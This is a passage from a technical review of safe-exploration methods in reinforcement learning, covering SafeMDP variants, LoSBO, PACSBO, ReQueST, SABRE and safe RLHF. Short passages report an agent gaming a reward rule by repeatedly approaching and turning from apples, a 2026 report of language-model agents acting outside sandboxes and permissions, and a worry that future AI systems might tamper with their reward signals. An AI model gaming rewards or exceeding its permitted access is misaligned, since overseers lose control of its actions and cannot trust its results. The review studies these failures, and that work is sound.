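*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) changes two of SafeMDP's conditions to allow for actions with random outcomes, such as a rover skidding on terrain it knows. It assumes that the agent knows the probability of each outcome. Before the agent heads for a new state, every state where it might land must be safe. From each of those states, it must also be able to return to the earlier safe set with probability 1, however often it skids, without ever entering an unsafe state. The algorithm finds the states that meet these conditions by repeatedly removing any that fail, much as a shield's designer computes recoverable states from a finite model.

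In the main test, a simulated robot crossed eight maps with hazards such as craters. It moved as intended with probability 0.35 and otherwise slid diagonally to either side. In 80 trials, it always reached the goal and never entered an unsafe state. An earlier method that did not account for this randomness reached the goal in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%. These results are strong, but 80 trials without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate above 3%.

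For continuous states, Shinde and colleagues drop the guaranteed return because tracking the exact set would take too much computation. Over 425 runs, this version reached the goal in 70% of runs and had violations in 7%, while the earlier method reached the goal in 42% and had violations in 50%. When they let the agent lower β whenever it got stuck, it reached the goal in 88% of runs but had violations in 10%.

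They also applied the method to a robot arm that had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any by more than 18 degrees. In simulation, the more cautious of two settings had no violations in 55 trials and succeeded in 76%. The less cautious setting succeeded in 82% but had violations in 4%. A real arm then pushed past weighted crisp tubes in two arrangements without tipping any too far.

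### Cheaper estimates

The standard Gaussian-process calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as much data takes eight times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement affects only the states within a fixed distance λ, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has. The paper's algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps the rest of SafeMDP's structure but adds a second phase in which the agent collects reward inside the safe set.

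They need a known Lipschitz constant L but no limit on an RKHS norm. The error margin is

Lλ + a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate.

The first part never disappears, because the average includes neighbours whose true values differ. L was set to 0.08 and λ to 1. In the Mars experiment, where the slope limit was 29 degrees, a permanent margin of 0.08 would keep the agent off most ground steeper than about 25 degrees.

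On that terrain, the algorithm from Murali and colleagues took 0.79 seconds of computing time and had no violations, while a Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and had one. They also report that their algorithm found 1,979 safe states and the other method found 674. The figure of 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct places on one map, because the map had only 1,600 squares (40 by 40) and about a sixth of them were unsafe. The gain in speed is more convincing because it follows from how the estimator works. However, the algorithm needs more measurements, so the faster computation may not be worthwhile for a robot whose movements are slow or expensive.

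### What each method still needs

| Method | Initial safe set? | Known transitions? | Known limit on smoothness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt (2015) | Yes | Not applicable, as it can switch to any safe setting | Yes, Lipschitz constant and RKHS norm |
| SafeMDP (2016) | Yes | Yes, without randomness | Yes, Lipschitz constant and RKHS norm |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) | Yes, with a policy that returns to rest | No | Yes, including Lipschitz constants |
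| Prajapat and colleagues (2025) | Yes, with a policy that stays inside it | No | Yes, Lipschitz constants and RKHS norm |
| Shinde and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes, as probabilities | Yes, RKHS norm, which also gives a Lipschitz constant |
| Vignola and colleagues (2026) | No, but a policy that is safe under all initial models | No | Yes, RKHS norm |
| Murali and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes, without randomness | Yes, Lipschitz constant only |

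Designers no longer need to know the transitions if they can supply a suitable starting policy. But every method still relies on a known limit on how quickly the measured quantity can change between nearby points, because otherwise a measurement at one point would give no information about the point next to it.

### Why exploration cannot cross an unsafe gap

Suppose a ravine separates a rover's plateau from a second plateau that is just as safe. If the nearest unsafe point is at distance D from the rover, safety must fall from its value r at the rover's position to below the threshold h within that distance, so a correct Lipschitz constant L satisfies r − h < LD. A measurement at the rover's position certifies points as safe up to a distance of (r − h)/L, which is less than D. The certified area therefore always ends before the ravine, and no series of such measurements can extend the safe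 set across it.

A Gaussian process whose kernel treats distant points as similar can sometimes do better, because its lower bound may exceed the threshold on the far side even if it does not in between. SafeOpt could then switch directly to a setting on the far side. SafeMDP's reachability condition still excludes the second plateau, because the rover would have to drive through the ravine to get there.

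The same problem arises with policies. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but if it shifts its route from one side to the other in small steps, some of the routes in between hit the obstacle. García and Fernández's parking agent did switch sides, but it had no guarantee against collisions. Prajapat et al. and Vignola et al. guarantee only that their agents come close to the best policy they can reach through gradual changes that stay safe throughout, so a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

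A safety margin can cut off places that could be reached safely. A drone 2 metres wide fits through a gate 2.2 metres wide, but if it must keep 0.2 metres clear on each side, it needs 2.4 metres and cannot reach anything beyond the gate. More accurate measurements may allow a smaller margin and let the drone through, but they cannot remove a physical barrier, such as a ravine that a ground robot cannot cross.

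People can get around the problem by supplying more knowledge at the start. SafeOpt's initial safe set can include settings on both sides of a gap. SafeMDP requires a safe path between any two initial states, so someone would have to carry the rover to the second plateau and start a separate exploration there.

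## Can a designer check the assumptions of Gaussian-process methods?

A designer can usually confirm that a few settings are safe and measure a sensor's noise. But most Gaussian-process guarantees also require an upper limit on the unknown function's RKHS norm, and nobody has a reliable way to work out that limit in advance. The limit determines β, the multiplier in the lower bound μ − βσ.

Suppose the estimate μ at some point is 1.0, the uncertainty σ is 0.4 and the safety threshold is 0. With β = 2, the lower bound μ − βσ is 0.2, so the agent may try the point. With the same measurements and β = 3, the bound is −0.2, so the agent may not try it.

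### Where the multiplier comes from

SafeOpt and its relatives belong to Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that use a statistical model to choose which setting to try next. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula that researchers most often use to analyse these algorithms:

β = B + R · √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

- B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of the unknown function.
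- R limits the noise. The formula assumes that large measurement errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R.
- γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the function.
- δ is the allowed probability that the function leaves its bounds anywhere, at any time.

If R is 0.1, γ is 5 and δ is 0.01, the second term is about 0.46. Making δ ten thousand times smaller raises it only to 0.63, but raising the norm limit by one raises β by one. In the example above, raising the norm limit from 1.54 to 2.54 raises β from 2 to 3, which excludes a point that the lower limit admits.

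Measurements can show that the norm limit B is too low, but not that it is high enough. In the previous section's car example, the three measurements were exact, so R was zero and β was equal to B. With the kernel used there, any function that passes through those measurements has a norm of at least 1.73. A limit of β = 2 is consistent with the data, but so is a function whose norm is much larger because it passes through the same points and then drops sharply at 22 m/s, perhaps because the brakes overheat.

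Engineering knowledge does not help much either. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm. For many common kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that grows when the function varies quickly, which gives an intuition for it but not a number. Other expressions approach the norm from below, so they don't give an upper limit, or they need exact values of a function that the agent can observe only with noise. An engineer may know that a car loses at most 4 metres of stopping room for each extra m/s, but nobody has shown how to turn realistic knowledge of that kind into an upper limit on the norm, except in trivial cases.

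Much of learning theory avoids this difficulty because it only requires the norm to be finite. SafeOpt requires a numerical bound, B, on the norm before the first trial, because tuning B by watching for crashes would involve the very failures the method is meant to prevent.

### Setting the multiplier by hand

In practice, researchers have simply chosen a value for β. Fiedler and colleagues found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work, including β = 2 in the SafeMDP experiments on Mars terrain. They knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid formula. The valid formulas often gave values so conservative that the agent could not explore. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) add in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that some were hard to compute.

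To see how often β = 2 fails, the 2024 paper generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, the researchers drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the function stayed within μ ± 2σ everywhere. On average, a function left those bounds for 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the bounds failed far more often for some functions than for others.

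A function can go outside its bounds without the agent trying an unsafe setting. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They gave it the correct kernel and a Lipschitz constant slightly above the true one, and varied only β or the norm limit. They measured performance as the value of the best setting found, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the true maximum is 100%.

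| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm limit 2.5, too low | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm limit 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm limit 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, described below | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

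The paper's text emphasises the worst function, on which 2,862 of 10,000 runs had a violation with β = 2. The average was lower, at about 4%, but that is still above the intended failure probability of 1%, and a designer doesn't know which kind of function a real machine has.

Setting a very high norm limit does not solve the problem, because two thirds of the runs never started when the limit was twice the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues add that it is hard to judge what "very high" would mean without concrete numerical limits on the norm. They acknowledge that SafeOpt with a hand-set β has worked on real machines, but conclude that in practice it produces cautious behaviour and does not enforce a hard constraint. This conclusion seems fair. Their 2025 paper repeats the 2024 results for control engineers, so it does not independently confirm them.

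### Using a Lipschitz constant instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose to leave the norm out of the safety check. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After measuring the value y at a setting x₀, it adds a setting x to the safe set if

y − E − L · (distance from x₀ to x) ≥ threshold.

The proof is that the true value at x₀ is at least y − E and can fall by at most L times the distance from x₀ to x. If the limits E and L are both right, it is certain that the agent never tries an unsafe setting, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability.

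For the car, let L be 4 metres for each m/s and E be half a metre. If a test at 10 m/s leaves 33.75 metres and the threshold is 5 metres, the agent may try speeds up to about 17.1 m/s. The agent still uses the Gaussian process to choose which permitted speed to try next, but a mistake in the Gaussian process can no longer make the agent unsafe. The designer can therefore adjust β freely, even during a run, to speed up exploration.

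Because of this separation, SafeOpt's proof that the agent eventually finds the best reachable setting no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could get stuck in unusual cases, although they saw none. They also recommend setting E to twice the true noise limit if false alarms are a serious concern. Otherwise, a safe setting close to the threshold can produce a reading below it and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

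LoSBO had no violations and performed better than SafeOpt did with the correct norm limit. The performance result is more informative because the theorem already ruled out violations, given that the researchers calculated L from the true function, added 10%, and drew the noise from a bounded range. The experiment does not show what happens when a designer gets L wrong.

On ice, where the car brakes at 2 m/s², a test at 10 m/s ends with the car 15 metres from the wall. With L still at 4, LoSBO then permits speeds up to about 12.4 m/s, at which the car stops only 1.7 metres from the wall. This value of L is too low for ice, because the distance left falls by 5 metres for each additional m/s at a speed of 10 m/s, and by more at higher speeds.

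### Is a Lipschitz constant any easier to find?

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself a delicate problem. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, describe estimating the constant as "similarly nontrivial" to estimating the norm.

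Fiedler and colleagues agree that an agent can't safely learn a Lipschitz constant from data. It would have to try settings to find out how steep the function is, and it would need to know already that those settings were safe. But they say the constant can come from physics or a detailed simulator, as it can for the car. The car's stopping distance, v²/2b, grows by v/b metres for each extra m/s, so if the car never exceeds 20 m/s and always brakes at 2 m/s² or more, L is at most 10. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for the norm.

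The advantage depends on knowing the weakest possible braking rate, which the designer of a hand-written model also needs to know. The Lipschitz test also makes the agent more cautious, since with L = 10 it permits only 12.8 m/s on the dry road. For a setting with no clear physical meaning, such as a weight in a neural network, a designer may know as little about the Lipschitz constant as about the norm.

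### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO, the algorithm in the 2024 paper by Tokmak and colleagues, estimates the norm as it goes. It starts from the norm of the Gaussian process's own estimate, which approaches the true norm from below as measurements accumulate. An estimate that is too low is dangerous, so PACSBO corrects it in two steps:

1. A small neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, predicts the true norm from the norm of the current estimate and the density of the measurements.
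2. The algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements and computes their norms. The final limit must be at least their average plus a margin for having drawn only a finite number.

With few measurements, the random functions vary widely, so the limit is high. It falls with more data. In an example with a true norm of 1, the limit was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

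The guarantee assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Tokmak and colleagues say this assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the designer has restricted the random functions too tightly. When they deliberately assumed the function was smoother than it was, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings but PACSBO did not. They had a guarantee for the norm estimate but had not yet proved that the whole algorithm was safe.

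The 2025 method supplies that proof. It generates 1,000 random functions, ranks them by norm, discards some of the largest and uses the largest that remains. The required reliability determines how many it may discard, which is nearly 80 with the paper's settings. With those settings, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that a run will be safe with a probability of about 89%. Few people would accept an 11% risk of damaging a robot, although the algorithm did better than this in the experiments.

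Instead of requiring a known norm, the proof assumes that the true function's norm and those of the random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. The designer chooses how to generate the random functions, but Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that the true function comes from, so the choice of generator reflects a prior belief about that function. They argue that this is still better than a fixed guess because the limit on the norm responds to data. This is an improvement, but the designer must now make an assumption about a generator instead of a single number, and it is no easier to check before the first trial.

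In a test on 200 functions, the method set the limit too low for only two. The test functions came from the same kernel as the random ones and were generated in much the same way, so the test mainly shows that the method works when its assumption is nearly true.

In the more demanding reinforcement-learning experiments, the researchers trained policies in six standard simulations and then changed the simulations, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander task. The new algorithm had to improve each policy by learning a constant correction to its actions. It stayed safe and raised the reward in all six. SafeOpt with a low norm limit often violated the safety constraints, including by crashing the lander, and with a high limit it mostly explored too little or stopped early. The new algorithm also tuned two settings of a controller that balances a real pendulum, without an unsafe trial in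 30 iterations.

### The wrong length scale

A norm is only meaningful for a particular kernel, so a limit on the norm that is right for one lengthscale can be wrong for another. In the car example, the influence of a measurement faded over a lengthscale of 10 m/s. If the designer had chosen 40 m/s and kept β at 2, a single test at 10 m/s would have permitted speeds of up to 35 m/s, even though the car hits the wall at anything above 25.3 m/s.

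*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) explains that if the designer chooses the kernel's settings badly, σ no longer measures the model's error well and the bounds can be too narrow.

Fiedler and colleagues tested a lengthscale four times too long, with everything else correct. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but also say that the worst function had violations in 943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43%. At least one figure must be wrong, because the worst function's violation rate cannot be lower than the average. Both figures are far above the intended 1%. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right lengthscale made almost no difference to performance, which suggests that the lengthscale deserves more attention than the type of kernel.

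A very short lengthscale is a poor choice too, since one that was five times too short slowed exploration considerably. Shinde and colleagues say their method needs a lengthscale short enough that distant unexplored states count as unsafe, but long enough that a measurement at the edge of the safe set reveals enough for the set to grow.

### Contact, cliffs and other jumps

Some dangers begin abruptly, as when a robot arm touches a table or a rover reaches the edge of a cliff. A safety function that jumps at such a point has no Lipschitz constant and no finite norm for the usual kernels, so neither SafeOpt nor LoSBO can guarantee safety.

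Researchers who use Gaussian processes to learn how robots move have met the same difficulty. *Data-efficient Model Learning and Prediction for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks* (2019) notes that a standard approach does not support predictions through discontinuous motion. *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (2020) lists jumps among the things its method cannot learn, because the method has to approximate the unknown motion with a polynomial.

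A continuous change can also be too steep for practical purposes. The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues gives the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a at every step. With a = 0.9999, the system slowly settles, but with a = 1.0001, the distance grows exponentially and is about 22,000 times larger after 100,000 steps. Changing a controller setting so that a crosses 1 therefore changes the outcome enormously. Tokmak and colleagues estimate separate norms for small regions around the measured settings because a single norm for the whole space would also have to cover the steep, unsafe part.

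Sometimes the designer can choose a smoother safety function. For example, the height of the ground changes abruptly at a cliff, but a rover's distance to the edge changes by at most one metre for each metre it moves. Safety then depends on the rover having a sensor that can detect the edge.

### Noise with large errors

The formula for β assumes that very large measurement errors are extremely rare. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, say this is false for radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and network delays. *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (2019) also lists network delays, along with prices in finance and insurance. Such noise is also a problem for LoSBO, because the noise may have no upper limit to use as E. If one reading for the car is 5 metres too high and E does not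 allow for it, LoSBO with L = 4 permits speeds 1.25 m/s higher than it should.

Tokmak and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating the noise. Before each trial, the algorithm draws many random errors from the noise distribution and takes the largest as its limit. With one function to measure, it needs about 500 draws before the first trial and 1,400 before the hundredth to ensure, with 99% confidence over the whole run, that at most 1% of errors exceed the limit. The method also allows the noise to differ from one setting to another.

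The designer has to know the noise distribution well enough to sample from it. This is often possible. For example, a designer can safely measure a radar's noise by pointing it at a fixed target thousands of times. But the proof still requires a known RKHS norm.

### An environment that changes

SafeOpt assumes that all its measurements come from the same function. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) points out that this means assuming safe decisions stay safe. The basic version of LoSBO makes the same assumption, since it never removes a setting from the safe set. The car might learn on a dry road that it can brake from 20 m/s and stop with 15 metres to spare. If rain then reduces its braking from 8 to 5 m/s², the same speed leaves no room.

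One remedy is a kernel that includes time, so that old measurements gradually count for less. The designer must then specify how quickly the environment can change, which is another limit to get right. Another remedy is to measure the cause of the change, such as the wetness of the road, and treat it as part of the input. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) notes that this second approach is guaranteed to find the best setting only if each condition recurs often, which is impractical if the environment keeps changing.

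### Many settings at once

SafeOpt, like the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, checks its conditions on a grid, which according to Fiedler and colleagues becomes impractical with more than about three settings. A coarser grid saves computation, but its points may lie so far apart that SafeOpt cannot certify any neighbour of a safe point. In the 2025 experiments by Tokmak and colleagues, SafeOpt barely explored on two simulated walking robots with six and eight settings, even with a norm limit low enough to be dangerous. Their own method improved the rewards because it uses a separate, finer grid in each small region.

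Fiedler and colleagues avoid the grid in a variant called LoS-GP-UCB. LoSBO's safe set consists of balls around the settings it has measured, and an ordinary optimiser can search each ball separately. On functions of one variable, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt given the correct norm limit. The researchers also tested it on functions with up to ten variables.

Eight or ten settings are still very few for reinforcement learning, where a neural-network policy commonly has thousands of weights. In the walking-robot tests, ordinary reinforcement learning had already trained the whole policy in a simulator, where falls did no damage. The safe method then adjusted only one number for each action.

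## Can people teach the boundary by examples instead of writing it down?

If the designer of the car's braking guard lists only contact with the wall as unsafe, they can prove that the car never touches the wall, but the proof still holds if the car runs over a cyclist. Proofs and confidence bounds compare the agent's behaviour with the designer's definition of danger, so they cannot reveal a danger that the definition leaves out.

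A definition can also fail because the designer measures something that usually, but not always, accompanies what matters. In the arena with edges, the agent had to eat apples by walking up to them. An eaten apple vanishes, so Rahtz and colleagues wrote a rule that gave a bonus if a learned estimate of closeness to an apple reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The agent sometimes earned the bonus repeatedly without eating anything, by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away, then looking back and doing it again.

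Rules that define safety can fail in the same way as that rule for success. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that a language model can meet a limit on the average cost of its answers even when some of them are unsafe. If nine harmless answers cost −1 each and a harmful one costs 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero.

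Laboratories that train language-model agents define the permitted region with sandboxes and permissions. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that agents acted outside these limits in 2026.

People can often recognise a danger they would struggle to define, so several methods ask them to judge or provide examples, and a program learns the boundary from these. The Blocker of Saunders and colleagues also learns this way, but only from actions the agent attempts in the real environment.

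### Judging imagined trajectories

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let the agent's mistakes happen in a learned simulator instead. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), has three stages:

1. The program trains a simulator on recorded behaviour, so that it can predict what each action leads to.
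2. It generates imagined trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns to predict these labels. This stage repeats until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
3. The agent plans its actions using the simulator and the reward model, and carries them out in the real environment.

Labelling random trajectories would waste much of the person's time, so the program searches for informative ones. It looks for trajectories on which several versions of the reward model disagree, and for trajectories unlike any the person has already seen. It also looks for those with the highest predicted reward, which expose bad behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good, and those with the lowest, which give the person more unsafe states to label.

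In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it afterwards. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used human feedback only on real trajectories never learned to detect the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

This test was easier than a real task. A program with perfect knowledge of the map stood in for the person, and ReQueST could query any position on the map, whether or not the agent could reach it. An arbitrary camera image may make no sense to a person. In a car-racing game with images, ReQueST worked best when it showed only trajectories that were possible in its simulator. Reddy and colleagues also trained their simulators on random behaviour, which could itself enter unsafe states, and suggested safe demonstrations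 as an alternative.

### A three-dimensional test with real people

Rahtz and colleagues used human demonstrations and feedback. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall off. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 trajectories for training the simulator. The feedback took only another 10 person-hours. Contractors watched clips generated by the simulator and drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as the agent came too close to an edge.

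The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than an agent that used ordinary reinforcement learning. The ordinary agent, which lost one point per fall, learned to eat all three, but it fell more than 900 times first, even in the best case. When Rahtz and colleagues raised the penalty to 5 or 10 points, it failed to learn the task.

All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The agent did not need them to learn about the edge. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with a fall and repeated the whole process, the final agent was about as safe as before. They had not tried very hard to prevent human errors, and they expect that incentives to be careful would bring falls close to zero. That is plausible for an arena with a visible edge, though the contractors' work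 was monotonous, and people make mistakes when they are bored for eight hours.

Other results suggest the method was far from ready for a real robot. Planning a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. Rahtz and colleagues also chose the reward model's settings by checking how well agents performed in the actual arena, because tests on held-back feedback predicted performance poorly. They acknowledge that a designer could not do this in the real world, where such checks would risk the accidents the method is meant to avoid.

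### What people must recognise and the simulator must show

ReQueST works only if people recognise danger when they see it and the simulator depicts it correctly.

Rahtz and colleagues think people can recognise the dangers in most tasks of current interest. They are less confident about future AI systems, which might interfere with their own reward signals in ways that people cannot detect. Some dangers also give no warning. A person can see that a fall is close when the agent nears the edge of the arena, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment its grip opens. A simulator trained only on safe behaviour has no examples of a cup falling. Practice with plastic cups might help if the simulator generalises from them.

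Recent work on robots includes failures in the training data. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), researchers labelled recorded images by hand to show when sweets had fallen out of an open bag. The system then used a learned simulator, instead of hand-written equations, to work out which movements would lead to a spill. It took over when a person tried to pull the bag up sharply by the closed end.

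In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained such a simulator on images of a car that had to avoid two regions, but the data never showed the car entering one of them. The simulator wrongly predicted that a car in that region would jump to a safe place, so an agent planning with it would treat the region as harmless.

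Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat very uncertain predictions as failures. As in SOOPER, the system measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, and it avoids an action if the difference exceeds a threshold. They report that this prevented failures in three tasks, including one in which a person steered a robot arm to remove blocks from a Jenga tower. They set the threshold so that at least a chosen share of familiar transitions, such as 95%, stay below it. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar dangers that also stay below the threshold, because the networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

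*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a system that compares predictions with what happens and becomes more cautious when the errors grow. As with a model monitor, this works only if the error shows up early enough for the robot to react.

The simulator can also lose safety-relevant information before it predicts anything. These systems compress each image into a short list of numbers, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe state and an unsafe one can end up with the same list. The system must then permit both or block both. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one that used a separate compression trained only on safety labels blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

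### Asking only about doubtful cases

A person can also judge real situations after the agent has left them. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must learn to avoid stairs, electrical cords and its owner's possessions. Their algorithm, SABRE, selects possible actions in situations the robot has met, and the owner labels each one safe or unsafe between runs. The owner never has to intervene while the robot is moving.

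SABRE starts with a class of candidate safety functions, each of which labels every state-action pair as safe or unsafe. The agent asks whether particular pairs are safe, and each answer rules out the candidates that don't match it. The agent follows only policies that are safe according to every remaining candidate, or one policy that the designer already knows to be safe. Within these limits, it seeks out states where the candidates give different labels, so that its next questions will rule out more of them.

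Suppose a car approaches the wall at 20 m/s and decides ten times a second whether to coast or brake fully at 8 m/s². All the candidates permit braking, but they disagree about how close to the wall the car may still coast. A person has confirmed that coasting at 40 metres is safe. The car coasts there, reaches 38 metres and brakes. After the run, the person says that coasting at 38 metres would also have been safe. Each later run coasts 2 metres closer to the wall, until the person says no at 26 metres, because coasting there would leave the car 24 metres from the wall and it needs 25 to stop. The agent now knows the boundary to within 2 metres and has never crossed it.

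Bennett and colleagues prove that the agent never takes an unsafe action, with certainty and not just with high probability, if three conditions hold:

- The true safety function is one of the candidates.
- The designer knows at least one policy that is always safe, such as staying still.
- Every answer is correct.

If the person wrongly says yes at 26 metres, the car coasts to 24 metres on the next run and hits the wall at 4 m/s. Leaving the correct candidate out is just as dangerous, as it was with Fulton and Platzer's list of models. Bennett and colleagues call it a major limitation that the method needs a correct class of candidates and a known safe policy.

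Under further technical conditions, SABRE also finds a nearly optimal safe policy with few questions. Getting ten times closer to the best possible return takes at least ten times as many runs, but the number of questions grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. In a small simulation with five steps per run, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 runs and asked about roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met. The simulation confirms the theorem but doesn't test its conditions, because the answers were always correct and the true safety function was among the candidates.

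### Inferring the boundary from safe behaviour

Some methods infer the constraints from demonstrations instead of asking people questions. If a driver takes a long route when a shortcut would save time, the shortcut is probably dangerous. Inverse constraint learning formalizes this idea. It trains an agent to maximize reward, then marks as forbidden the states that the agent visits but the expert avoids. It retrains the agent under the new constraint and repeats the comparison.

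*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions this procedure finds the irrecoverable states as well as the failures themselves. A driver who never hits the wall never enters an irrecoverable state either, so forbidding those states too would not change how the driver behaves. The demonstrations therefore cannot show whether the driver is avoiding only the wall or the irrecoverable states as well.

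This can be an advantage, since the agent gets the boundary it needs without anyone calculating stopping distances. But the boundary is right only for the expert's car and road. If the expert demonstrated on a dry road, the agent would learn that 26 metres is enough to stop from 20 m/s, but on ice it needs 100. A hand-written list that names only the wall as unsafe would still be correct on ice.

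Other recent methods use demonstrations differently. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains a policy to visit states and choose actions about as often as the expert does, without estimating the constraint. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) expresses constraints in terms of a few tracked points in an image, which a robot can then use to plan. The method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) accepts some potentially unsafe steps in exchange for more reward, so it suits soft constraints better than hard ones.

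### Learning from preferences without leaving the safe region

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences, by asking people which of two answers is better. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, want every policy that runs during such training to be safe, including the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tries out to see which changes help. Each safety requirement sets a minimum for the policy's average harmlessness score, and the margin is the amount by which the policy exceeds it. The algorithm maximises

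average helpfulness + η · Σ log(margin),

where the sum runs over the requirements and η sets how strongly the algorithm avoids the boundary. As a margin shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit. Halving the margin doubles the push away from the boundary.

Evaluators judge whether individual answers are acceptable, and the algorithm uses their judgments to estimate each margin cautiously. It also limits every update so that no margin can shrink by more than half. For example, a margin of 0.4 will be at least 0.2 after the next update.

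The guarantee holds with high probability, but the designer must already have a policy that meets every requirement by some margin. Chen and colleagues suggest using a language model already fine-tuned on good examples. The designer must also know how an answer's true score affects the chance that an evaluator approves it, and how quickly scores can change as the policy changes. This limit on how quickly scores change resembles the smoothness limits that Gaussian-process methods need.

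In a test on a language model with 3 billion parameters, the algorithm adjusted only eight added parameters. It raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and no policy it tried fell below the safety requirement. A method without safe exploration reached 2.94, but 43.5% of the policies it tried fell below the requirement. The requirement again limited only an average.

Other AI models simulated the evaluators in this test. In each round, 256 simulated evaluators judged each of 1,024 answers for safety, for a total of about 79 million judgments over 300 rounds. At one second per judgment, a person working without a break would need two and a half years.
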